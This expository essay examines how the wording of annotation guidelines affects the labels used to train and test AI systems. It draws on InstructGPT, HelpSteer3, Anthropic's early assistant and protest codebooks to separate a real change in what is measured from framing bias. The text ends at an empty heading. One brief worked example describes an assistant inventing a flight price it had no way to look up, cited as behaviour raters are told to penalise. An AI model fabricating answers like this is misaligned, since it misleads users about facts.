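# When the wording of annotation guidelines defines what is measured and when it biases the labels

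## What do annotation guidelines do, and why is a change in labels hard to interpret?

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions, definitions, examples and question wording that people follow when they label data for an AI system. A guideline for spotting hate speech, for instance, will usually define hate speech, give a few examples, and end with a question and some boxes to tick. Developers train and test models on these labels, so the wording can affect how a system behaves. When the wording changes, the labels often change too. Sometimes the developers intended this, because they had decided that raters should judge something else. At other times the new wording has only nudged raters towards one answer to the same question. Developers should keep the first kind of change and undo the second, but the two look much alike in the labels.

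### What raters do

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide annotation into labelling (such as naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (such as scoring an essay) and production (such as writing a caption for a video). Choosing the better of two AI responses is a form of evaluation, and the result is a preference label. A preference label records that a rater judged one response better than another, or gave a response a score. Developers use these labels to train or test a model.

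A well-documented case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. A contractor read a user's request and several model outputs, scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the outputs from best to worst. Much of the guideline for the final evaluations covers conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Contractors should normally rank a truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They may do the reverse if one output is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task lies outside "high stakes" domains such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask which output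 they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Some later guidelines are more detailed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 6,400 annotators, who compared two responses on a six-grade scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", or marked neither as valid. The guidelines listed overall helpfulness as the first priority, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. They also explained how to weigh errors. If a user wants to know who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response with the right team but the wrong date and city should be rated above one with the right date and city but the wrong team, even though a rater who only counted errors would choose the second.

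Anthropic did nearly the opposite with its early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Developers often buy such labels from outside companies and agree with them on the instructions, including corner cases, before the work starts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author still updates. Models now produce much of the data for training other models, but Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own "innate values".

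The labels steer a language model indirectly, through a reward model that takes in a request and a response and gives the response a score. Developers train the reward model so that the responses raters preferred tend to score higher. The gap between two scores represents the odds that a rater would prefer one response to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). The developers then have the language model write new responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests and no human labels in this last stage. The raters' choices therefore affect how a great many responses are scored that no rater ever saw. The InstructGPT reward model scored these responses without the guideline, since it took in only the request and the response.

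### From an idea to a label

AI researchers have borrowed a vocabulary from social science for describing how a vague idea becomes a measurement. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), the political science paper it comes from, was concerned with disputed ideas such as democracy and distinguishes four levels. The background concept is the broad, loosely bounded set of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition for the purpose at hand. They then devise an operationalization, which is the question, scale and procedure they will use to measure the concept as defined. Applying the procedure to cases gives scores, which in annotation are the labels.

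Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the scheme to AI, using the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers everything anyone might mean by "demeaning", for every social group. To systematize it, a team might choose three groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. To operationalize it, the team picks annotators, writes a guideline that defines each pattern with examples and counterexamples, and runs a pilot. The annotators then count the patterns in each output.

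Keeping the levels apart separates two kinds of objection. Someone may object that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, which is a complaint about the definition. Someone else may accept the definition but object that annotators keep missing a pattern because the guideline explains it badly. Adcock and Collier count only the second objection as a matter of measurement validity. They want the first to be debated separately, as a question about what the concept ought to be.

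Annotation guidelines fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Wallach and colleagues list them among the measurement instruments, at the third level, but also want them to describe the concept, which belongs to the second. One document therefore contains both the definition and the question raters answer. Sometimes there is no definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes evaluations that go directly from a vague idea to a procedure, for example by having crowdworkers mark outputs as stereotyping or not, so each rater has to supply the missing definition. An edit to a guideline can thus change the definition, the method of measurement, or both, and the editor may not know which.

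Two standards for judging labels, reliability and construct validity, come from the same tradition. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which labels capture the construct (the property, such as helpfulness or harmfulness) that their users take them to capture. Developers mostly check reliability, by measuring how often raters agree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a weighted agreement score of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect, though they computed it after removing outlying annotations and the comparisons on which raters differed most. Harvey and colleagues point out that agreement figures like these can't establish validity, because raters may all misread the concept in the same way. Nor can they establish it when a guideline changes, because raters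 might agree as closely under the new wording as under the old, but on different answers.

### What a framing effect is

A framing effect is a change in people's choices that follows a change in how the same options are described. In the classic demonstration, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and the period after it, while others read that 10 die. For radiation, the first group read that all 100 live through the treatment, and the second that none die. The first group also read how many people were alive after one year and five years, and the second how many had died.

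Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% favoured radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about death. They argue that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman regard this as a failure of reasoning because it violates invariance (or description invariance), the principle that a preference should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads.

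The verdict looks secure because arithmetic shows that the two sentences report the same fact. If 90 out of 100 people live, then 10 die. The verdict still depends on the assumption, which later writers call information equivalence, that a patient can infer nothing relevant from a doctor's choice to speak of survival rather than death. But two versions of an annotation guideline seldom come with numbers to compare, and often no one has a similar way to check that they mean the same thing.

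### Why moved labels do not show an error

Raters learn what to look for from the annotation guidelines. If the guidelines change and raters then label the same items differently, they may simply have understood the new instructions. A change in labels is therefore harder to interpret than a change in a thermometer's readings, which would show that the thermometer was faulty if the water had not changed.

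*Instruction sensitivity* is any change in labels that follows a change in the guideline. It combines *specification*, the change that occurs because the new wording makes raters judge a different construct, and *framing bias*, the change that occurs even though the construct is the same. Only the total is observable, so a shift of ten points could be all specification, all framing bias or some of each. Unchanged labels don't rule out either effect, since the two can cancel.

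Some changes in instructions clearly change what is being measured. Bai and colleagues told one set of crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response and another set to choose the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, which means that they tended to pick the wrong response. The conversations also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but the two groups were clearly given different tasks rather than different framings of the same task. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the task deliberately when developing InstructGPT. They had raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They write that their instructions "evolved" partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure.

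An experiment on tweets is much harder to classify. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts of the task. Everyone had the same definitions, but the layouts differed in whether the two judgements shared a screen and in which order they came. With both on one screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language, they marked 33.5%. The rates for offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the layouts.

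The definitions never changed, and some of the differences between layouts are probably something like framing bias. Kern and colleagues suspect that tired raters did worse work in the second half of the longer layouts. But they do not decide whether the layout effects are errors in general. They write that if each tweet has one true label, the effects are noise, and if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the researchers have shifted the concept by their choice of layout. Such a shift might happen because a rater who sees both boxes may come to treat hate speech as whatever is worse than merely offensive, while a rater who sees one box has no such contrast to work with. The experiment shows that layout matters, but it was not designed to show whether the effects are noise or a shift in the concept.

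Keeping the same word does not guarantee the same construct either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They also propose a test for genuine preferences, which should stay the same under equivalent wordings. The test seems sensible, but it requires first establishing that the wordings are equivalent, which is the hard part with guidelines.

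### One comparison under four wordings

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks an AI system whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A is blunt and complete. It states that regular ibuprofen use can raise blood pressure, weaken lisinopril's effect and damage the kidneys, names the people most at risk, and suggests an alternative painkiller. Answer B is cautious and partial. It says only that the two medicines can interact and that the user should speak to a pharmacist.

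Real guidelines differ on how to treat this pair. Under the HelpSteer3 rules, raters should flag a request for medical advice and skip it, so the pair would get no label. InstructGPT raters labelling training data put helpfulness first, so they would probably have chosen A. In the final InstructGPT evaluations, the exception for much more helpful outputs would not have applied because the subject is medical. A rater who thought A slightly riskier should then have chosen B.

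Now keep the two answers fixed and vary only the question at the end of the guideline:

- "Which is better?"
- "Which would you rather receive?"
- "Which best fits the policy?"
- "Which is less bad?"

"Less bad" may affect a rater differently from "better", even though the two wordings seem logically equivalent, like the survival and mortality figures. "Less bad" suggests that both answers are poor, which may lead a rater to look for faults, and it is not obvious whether that rater would object more to A's bluntness or to B's omissions. "Which best fits the policy?" seems to be a different question from "Which is better?", unless the guideline has already defined "better" as "closer to the policy". Without that definition, if the policy is to refer all questions about drug interactions to a professional, a rater could choose B while thinking the policy foolish.

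"Which would you rather receive?" is the most awkward of the four. A nurse might prefer to receive A herself but think B is the better answer for a stranger whose kidney function she doesn't know, which suggests that preference and quality are separate questions. But Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters almost the same wording to settle hard cases when ranking overall quality, so they apparently treated the two as a single judgement.

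Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters choose A when asked "Which is better?" and 55 out of 100 do when asked "Which would you rather receive?". A developer who thinks the two questions mean the same thing will see the 15-point difference as framing bias and want to remove it, but one who thinks they mean different things will see the same difference as information about two constructs, which would be lost by averaging the results.

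## How can a guideline define what is being measured?

A developer who treats the 15-point difference as information about two constructs assumes that a label can be correct for one question and wrong for another. Political scientists make the same assumption when they use annotation guidelines, which they call codebooks, to sort news reports into categories such as "protest". Halterman and Keith (2026) state the assumption formally in *What is a protest anyway?*, which gives the best case for treating a change in labels as legitimate.

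### A label is correct relative to a codebook

Halterman and Keith assume that a text has one correct label under a given codebook, but that the correct label may differ between codebooks. In one of their examples, the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" does not describe a protest under a codebook that rules out violence by the participants, but it probably does under one that counts riots. An expert who applied both codebooks perfectly would therefore give the sentence two different labels.

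If an edit to the guideline changes the construct being measured from C to C′, raters should change some of their labels, and those who keep labeling as before are making errors. This sensitivity to instructions comes entirely from the change in what the guideline defines.

A label can change without anyone rereading the text. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose that annotators record which statements in a guideline apply to a text, without seeing the final categories. A fixed table then converts the recorded statements into categories, and a different table can convert the same record into different categories. In the broken windows example, a rater would record that the participants were violent, which one table would convert to "not a protest" and another to "protest". Framing can't explain the difference, because the rater made only one judgement.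 The method does require violence to be on the list of statements before annotation begins.

### Four ways to define a protest

Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of detail in codebook definitions. The simplest is the bare word, as in "Is this a protest?", used on the assumption that everyone already knows what a protest is. The next is a dictionary definition meant to suit many uses, such as defining a protest as a public and often organized display of dissent. The most specific is a stipulative definition, which gives the word a new meaning for a particular purpose. "Which is better?" is a bare-word question if the guideline doesn't explain "better". Anthropic's early crowdworkers mostly had only the bare words "helpful" and "harmful". The InstructGPT and HelpSteer3 rules for ranking responses are closer to stipulative definitions.

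Halterman and Keith compare four stipulative definitions of "protest" that researchers have used. They come from Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), a programme for extracting information from text; Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest; CAMEO, a coding scheme used in several machine-coded datasets of political events; and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States.

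| Codebook | Violence by protesters | Number of people | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Riots count | "A large number" | A public area, so probably not online |
| ACLED | Excluded | Three or more | In public and in person, not online |
| CAMEO | Riots are a type of protest | One is implicitly enough | No mention of online protests |
| CCC | Included | No minimum | Online protests included |

The codebooks differ on other points too. A lone prisoner's hunger strike is a protest under CAMEO but not under ACLED. ACE counts labour strikes, while ACLED counts them only if a demonstration accompanies them. CCC leaves them out because it lacks the resources to code them, not because of what "protest" means. Comparing the codebooks also took some interpretation, since Halterman and Keith record CCC as having no minimum size and including online protests, but the definition they quote for its class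 "protest" requires a crowd gathering in public.

In an earlier paper, *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Halterman and Keith mention a dataset on political violence in Pakistan that excludes all non-violent protests, which is nearly the reverse of ACLED's rule. They point out that researchers who apply such different definitions to the same news reports should not get the same measurements. So if two datasets disagree about how many protests took place in Pakistan, the disagreement alone is not evidence that either team's coders were careless.

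### Definitions that are unfit but not false

Halterman and Keith deny that any of the four codebooks is more accurate about protests than the others. Their position makes sense given a distinction that Hitchcock draws in *Definition*, a practical guide to defining terms, between reporting how people use a word and stipulating how to use it in some setting. A report is false if people don't use the word that way, as when someone says that the French word *fastidieux* means "fastidious". A stipulation is more like a promise combined with a request, because the writer undertakes to use the word in a certain way and asks readers to understand it that way. Like promises and requests, a stipulation can be unwise, but it is neither true nor false.

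Hitchcock gives the example of a school superintendent who had to comply with the US Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. The court had given no easily usable criterion, so the superintendent defined a segregated school as one in which more than 80% of the pupils belonged to a given minority race. Nobody could show that this definition was false, but a critic could argue that a school at 75% was also segregated in the court's sense. If so, the definition was unfit for its purpose of keeping the district within the law.

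The choice between definitions of "protest" also depends on purpose. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who suspects that large, peaceful protests make opposition seem less risky and so reduce the government's vote. That researcher needs a definition that excludes riots, as ACLED's does, while someone studying damage to shops would need one that includes them. Looking back on the measurement framework written with Collier, Adcock still holds that researchers should justify such choices by their goals and context rather than argue over which concept is true.

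The definition in a guideline cannot be completely arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes pure stipulation, which need not agree with earlier usage, from explication, which keeps some central uses of a word and settles the others to suit a purpose. Most guidelines for words like "protest" or "helpful" are probably explications, because raters and readers of the results already know the everyday meanings. A researcher could define "protest" to include football crowds without making a logical error, but almost everyone would misunderstand the findings.

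Hitchcock also warns against giving a word a technical meaning and then taking advantage of its ordinary one. In testing, "reliable" refers only to consistency, but a parent who hears that a maths test is reliable may well think it is a good test. Similarly, a developer could define "harmless" as "breaks none of our twelve rules" and then advertise a harmless model. If the raters applied the rules perfectly, the labels would be correct, but the advertisement would still mislead people.

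### Gaps in the definition and mistakes in applying it

Halterman and Keith identify errors in a definition by comparing it with what the researcher needed, so a definition can contain errors even if it can't be false. A *conceptualization error* occurs when the written definition leaves out something that matters, so that even a perfect rater gives labels the researcher did not want. A *scoring error* occurs when the definition is complete but a rater misapplies it. Suppose a researcher wants to exclude riots and a rater labels a riot as a protest. This is a conceptualization error if the codebook doesn't mention violence, and a scoring error if the codebook excludes violence but the rater forgot.

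To apply this distinction to any edit to a guideline, we can ask whether a perfect rater would change any labels because of it. If so, the edit has changed the specification. If only real raters would change their labels, the edit has affected only their scoring errors, and if it pushes those errors in one direction, it has caused framing bias. Halterman and Keith make a similar point about language models, which may label more accurately after the instructions are reformatted, although reformatting can't supply a missing part of the definition.

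The test is hard to use because nobody has a perfect rater to ask, and it isn't always clear what a perfect rater would do. If an edit adds an example of a protest at which a few people threw stones, the example might only illustrate the existing definition, or it might implicitly settle how much violence the definition allows. Halterman and Keith don't make this distinction. They count everything in a codebook, including examples and instructions, as part of conceptualization.

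Training, supervision and rest may reduce scoring errors, but a conceptualization error will remain until someone rewrites the definition.

### A simulation of an incomplete codebook

Halterman and Keith use a simulation to show how much trouble an incomplete definition can cause. It involves no real texts and no language model, only numbers that stand for events. Each event has an outcome Z, which in their running example would be the share of votes against the government:

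Z = β₀ + τD + β₁V + β₂X + ε

Here D is 1 if the event is a peaceful protest and 0 if not, and V is 1 if the event is violent and 0 if not. X is a background characteristic, such as how urban the area is, and ε is random noise. No event can be both a peaceful protest and violent. Halterman and Keith set the effect of a peaceful protest, τ, to 1 and the effect of a violent event, β₁, to −5. The imaginary researcher doesn't know these values and wants to estimate τ.

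Under the complete codebook, which excludes violence, the experts label an event as a protest only when D is 1. The incomplete codebook does not mention violence, so they label an event as a protest when either D or V is 1. Each run had 1,000 expert labels, with no scoring errors, and 10,000 machine labels. The machine labels followed the same codebook, but with random mistakes added at rates from zero to 20%. Halterman and Keith repeated the process 250 times.

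They then applied a statistical method that uses the expert labels to correct for mistakes in the machine labels. As a simpler example, suppose a model marks 30% of all articles as reporting protests, and on the articles that experts also labelled, its figure is five percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 25%. The simulation used the same logic to correct the estimated effect of protests.

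The corrected estimates were unbiased with the complete codebook, and they varied less from run to run when the machine labels were more accurate. The estimates were biased with the incomplete codebook, no matter how accurate the machine labels were.

The correction could not help because it treats the experts' labels as the truth, and the experts had also followed the incomplete codebook. Suppose, to use invented proportions, that nine of every ten events labelled as protests are peaceful and one is violent. Their average effect, compared with events of neither kind, is (9 × 1 − 5) / 10, or 0.4, although the true effect of a peaceful protest is 1. A more accurate labeller would only reproduce this mixture more closely, and more labels would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

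This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the estimate has to be wrong when violent events have a strong opposite effect and the codebook puts them in the same class as peaceful ones. The simulation explains how the bias arises, but it can't show how common or large it is in real research. It also assumes that every expert will count violent events if the codebook does not exclude them. Real experts would probably be divided, and some would leave riots out from habit.

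Still, the lesson seems to apply to preference labels too. If a developer wants cautious answers to medical questions but the guideline doesn't mention caution, some raters will reward the blunt answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril. Checking their work more carefully against the guideline won't help, because they have followed it.

### When is a codebook complete?

No codebook can cover every case, so Halterman and Keith propose two standards for deciding when one is complete enough. They admit that neither is fully satisfactory.

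The first is that the codebook should cover every aspect that experts in the field agree is relevant to the definition and might affect the later analysis. For protests, they suggest that experts would probably accept a codebook that covered all nine aspects in their comparison, which include violence, size, place and hunger strikes. Each of the four real codebooks fails to mention at least one of the nine. CAMEO, for example, has more than 700 words on protest but does not mention online protests.

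Experts can also all overlook the same aspect of a concept, and which aspects are relevant depends on what the labels are for. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) accordingly requires a definition to cover enough of the background concept for the context of use. Whether a definition does so is easier to judge for one study of protests and votes than for a general-purpose reward model, which will score responses to requests that nobody has thought of yet. It is also unclear who the experts on helpfulness would be.

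The second, practical standard is that two experts who work separately, with only the codebook to guide them, should agree almost perfectly. They get only the codebook so that they can't rely on what the researcher has in mind but has not written down. Halterman and Keith concede that the test has limited practical use, because it assumes experts who never misapply a definition. With real experts, a disagreement might come from a gap in the codebook or just a lapse of attention.

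Agreement between experts is no more conclusive than agreement between ordinary raters, as the simulation illustrates. Its experts follow a fixed rule under each codebook, so any two of them would agree on every event, and even the codebook that leaves out violence would pass the second test. Only the first test could reveal the omission, and only if the experts consulted had thought of violence.

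Both tests also require the codebook, which outsiders often don't have. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated earlier annotation studies and found that most had not published their codebooks. The researchers had to reconstruct the definitions from the published articles, using a language model to draft them and checking the drafts themselves. When two studies without published codebooks disagree, readers have little chance of telling whether the raters made mistakes or the definitions differed.

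### Questions with more than one correct answer

The argument assumes that each text has one correct label under a given codebook, as Halterman and Keith openly state. They exclude subjective and interpretive tasks, as well as truly ambiguous texts. They say they do this because their technical claims need the assumption, not because such tasks are unimportant.

In many preference judgements, such as "Which would you rather receive?", two raters can give opposite answers and both be correct. There is then no perfect rater whose labels could show whether an edit to the guideline has changed what is being measured, and no set of true labels for correcting the others. Harvey and colleagues note that even agreement between raters may mean little when the task is to state a preference.

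Preference guidelines, however, often settle some comparisons and leave others to the rater. Under the HelpSteer3 rule about the Euro 2024 winner, a rater who prefers the response with the wrong team has broken the rule. Halterman and Keith's argument applies to comparisons like that one just as it does to protests, but not to choices the guideline leaves to the rater, such as between a warm answer and a brisk one that are equally accurate.

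A developer could try to write enough rules to give every comparison a correct answer. Whether they should depends on whose judgement the labels are meant to record. If the developer already knows what "helpful" should mean, they can define it and check that raters follow the definition. But if they are collecting labels to find out what people consider helpful, a complete definition would replace the raters' opinions with the developer's.

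## Whose judgement is a label supposed to carry?

When a developer rewords a guideline and the labels change, we need to know whose judgement the labels should record to tell whether something has gone wrong.

### Applying a definition or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the guideline sets out one belief and raters apply it even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs labels of this kind if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views and the labels work like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher needs to learn how opinions about hate speech differ.

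Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better, but they object when dataset creators don't choose between them. One hate speech dataset they reviewed gave raters 11 criteria, but some depended on the rater's opinion, such as whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. Labels collected this way neither show the range of raters' opinions nor reflect one policy applied consistently.

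The choice also affects what disagreement means. In prescriptive annotation, it means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate. In descriptive annotation, it may be what the researcher hoped to find, or it may come from carelessness. One way to tell is to ask the same raters again later, since people who give the same answer twice probably mean it. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

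Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions as a remedy when labels depend on raters' values. This suits prescriptive annotation but could ruin a survey of those values.

### Three guidelines for the same posts

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had a different guideline.

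| Group | Question | Other guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard your own feelings and apply the detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

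Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The descriptive group's kappa is low even though its raters agreed 74% of the time, because most of their labels fell into one category. Raters who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time.

The study included a control group because the prescriptive group had both a different question from the descriptive group and a longer, more complex guideline. Control raters answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. They agreed with each other no more than the descriptive raters did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. So asking about "criteria" instead of personal feelings did not by itself increase agreement. Röttger and colleagues attribute the prescriptive group's higher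 agreement to its detailed guideline, and infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views.

The control group's prompt also left out the request to disregard personal feelings, so that request may explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it. The levels of agreement are not typical, because Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, and they put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement.

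### Agreement shows that raters followed the definition

A kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that the prescriptive group applied the same criteria in the same way, but no agreement figure shows that the criteria are valid. If a guideline defined hate speech as any post containing one of 50 listed words, raters would agree almost perfectly. Yet they would label a victim's post quoting an insult as hate speech and miss a threat that used none of the words.

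The descriptive labels may be accurate despite their kappa of 0.20. If people disagree about these posts, accurate labels will reflect that. Röttger and colleagues write that when a guideline encourages subjectivity, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is. Low agreement is hard to interpret even when the goal is consistency. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that overall figures don't show whether disagreement comes from raters' errors, real differences of opinion or a vague guideline.

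Researchers often know this and aim for high agreement anyway. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues felt that others would not accept their labels as valid without it.

### Three reasons to listen to a rater

Prescriptive and descriptive annotation differ in what raters do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons for developers to pay attention to the resulting labels.

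Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement. The designers have views about how their system should respond but no time to look at thousands of responses, so raters answer as they think the designers would. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it. This is close to prescriptive annotation. It makes sense to choose raters who tend to agree with the designers and to test them on examples the designers have already labelled.

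Raters may instead give *evidence*, which the designers would be irrational to ignore. The evidence may be about facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, in which case the raters need relevant knowledge. It may also be about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a joke offensive. For that, the designers need either a representative sample or raters who are good at judging what other people think. They should also record the proportions, because if 60% of a sample find a joke offensive, recording only "offensive" loses much of this information.

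Finally, raters may have *authority* to decide how a system should behave. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions count because of who made them rather than because they are correct. A lone crowdworker doesn't have this authority. Coyne suggests that a group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers have agreed to accept their decisions. Probably few commercial rating projects would meet these conditions.

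Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are extending the designers' judgement or giving evidence about facts, because they are all trying to reach the same answer. Coyne thinks it is the wrong check when they are giving evidence about a community's preferences or exercising authority, because they can then disagree without anything having gone wrong, as members of a legislature do when they vote differently.

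The appropriate role depends on the question. Coyne would generally let designers decide matters of style, ask knowledgeable people about factual accuracy, consult the community about offensiveness, and give the public a binding say on political controversies. A single comparison can therefore need more than one role. In the ibuprofen example, whether answer A is right about kidney damage is a factual question, but whether it is too blunt is largely a question of style. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for such qualities. Someone then has to decide how much each quality should count, and Coyne admits that this raises the question of the raters' role again.

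### Two approaches from 2022

Coyne uses the papers on OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant to illustrate the difference between extension and evidence. Both are from 2022 and now dated, but they are still useful because the researchers explained more openly than most whose judgement they wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. They looked to hire contractors who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, although this was not a strict cutoff. Coyne reasonably classes this arrangement as extension.

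However, Ouyang and colleagues also said they were aligning the model to the contractors' preferences and, indirectly, to those of the customers whose requests they used. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" mostly to their crowdworkers because their goal was "not to define or prescribe" it and they hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". They chose their regular crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement with the researchers, and later measured that agreement at only about 63%. Coyne classes the project as evidence, and on that view the crowdworkers may have noticed things the researchers missed. In a project based on extension, such low agreement would be a serious failure.

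But Bai and colleagues gave the crowdworkers more than two words of guidance. They told them that "lying isn't helpful" and linked to a page of worked examples. In one, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost, and the assistant gives an exact price that it had no way to look up. The comment underneath is "Never reward such behavior!" The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular crowdworkers on Slack. Coyne complains that this mixed the researchers' judgement with the crowdworkers' own.

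The complaint is somewhat convincing, but less so for the flight example. Crowdworkers can better judge whether the assistant is making things up if they know it has no internet access. Telling them this improves their evidence, whereas telling them how much politeness should matter would replace their judgement.

### One rewording under each role

In the ibuprofen example, 70 in 100 raters chose the blunt answer A when asked "Which is better?", and 55 in 100 chose it when asked "Which would you rather receive?". Whether this drop is specification or framing bias depends on the raters' role.

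| What the raters are doing | What the labels should record | How to classify the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Which answer the designers would choose | Framing bias, because the designers' choice is the same |
| Giving evidence about facts | Which answer would serve the patient better | Framing bias, because the medical facts are the same |
| Giving evidence about preferences | What people think or want | Specification, because what people think better and what they want for themselves are different things |
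| Exercising authority | What the raters decide | Specification, because they have decided a different question |

For extension and factual evidence, the target is independent of the rater's answer, and rewording the question doesn't change it. For preferences and authority, the developer wants to know the raters' own answers, so the question helps determine what the labels measure.

The "framing bias" in the table could come from either wording. Designers might believe that the better answer is the one customers would want to receive. Ouyang and colleagues came close to this with their rule that raters should settle borderline cases by which answer they themselves would rather receive. For designers like these, the second question expresses their standard more accurately, and "Which is better?" misled raters. Coyne allows for this case. Extension and evidence normally pull raters in different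 directions, but they can be combined if the designers want to follow someone else's judgement.

Classifying the fall as specification doesn't make the two sets of labels equally useful either. Suppose the raters are a representative group with authority over the assistant. If they say which answer they would rather receive, they are stating a preference as customers, not deciding what the assistant should tell a stranger with kidney disease. A developer who needs that decision has to ask them for it, and can't get it by averaging 70 and 55.

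A different rewording would give a different table. Asking "Which best fits the policy?" might simply be a clearer way to get raters to extend the designers' judgement. But if the raters are supposed to have authority, that question would return the decision to whoever wrote the policy.

### When raters don't know their role

The table assumes that all the raters understand what they are doing. Coyne doubts that they usually do. The InstructGPT raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, their own standards or the community's. If raters interpret it differently, the labels mix these standards. Coyne calls this *fragmentation* and suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

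Fragmentation makes a change in labels much harder to interpret. Suppose that 80% of raters would choose A if they were judging which answer is better for patients in general, but only 30% would if they were saying which one they would like to receive. Suppose also that raters don't all answer the question in front of them:

- Asked "Which is better?", 80 out of 100 judge what is better for patients and 20 say what they would like. A gets 64 + 6 = 70 votes.
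- Asked "Which would you rather receive?", 50 do each. A gets 40 + 15 = 55 votes.

These invented figures reproduce the 15-point fall, but the real difference between the two constructs is 50 points. Most of that difference is missing from the labels because many raters answered the wrong question. A developer might conclude that the two questions are nearly interchangeable, but neither set of labels measures either construct properly.

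Coyne gives a sample question for each role that a guideline might put raters into. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence about a community, and asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all suggests authority. Coyne did not test these questions on raters and leaves open how much instructions affect the way raters approach their task.

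In the hate speech experiment, raters in the control group had a question about criteria and a short definition, yet they agreed with each other about as little as those who gave their personal opinions. Changing one question may not be enough to change what raters think their job is.

### Does it matter what the designers intended?

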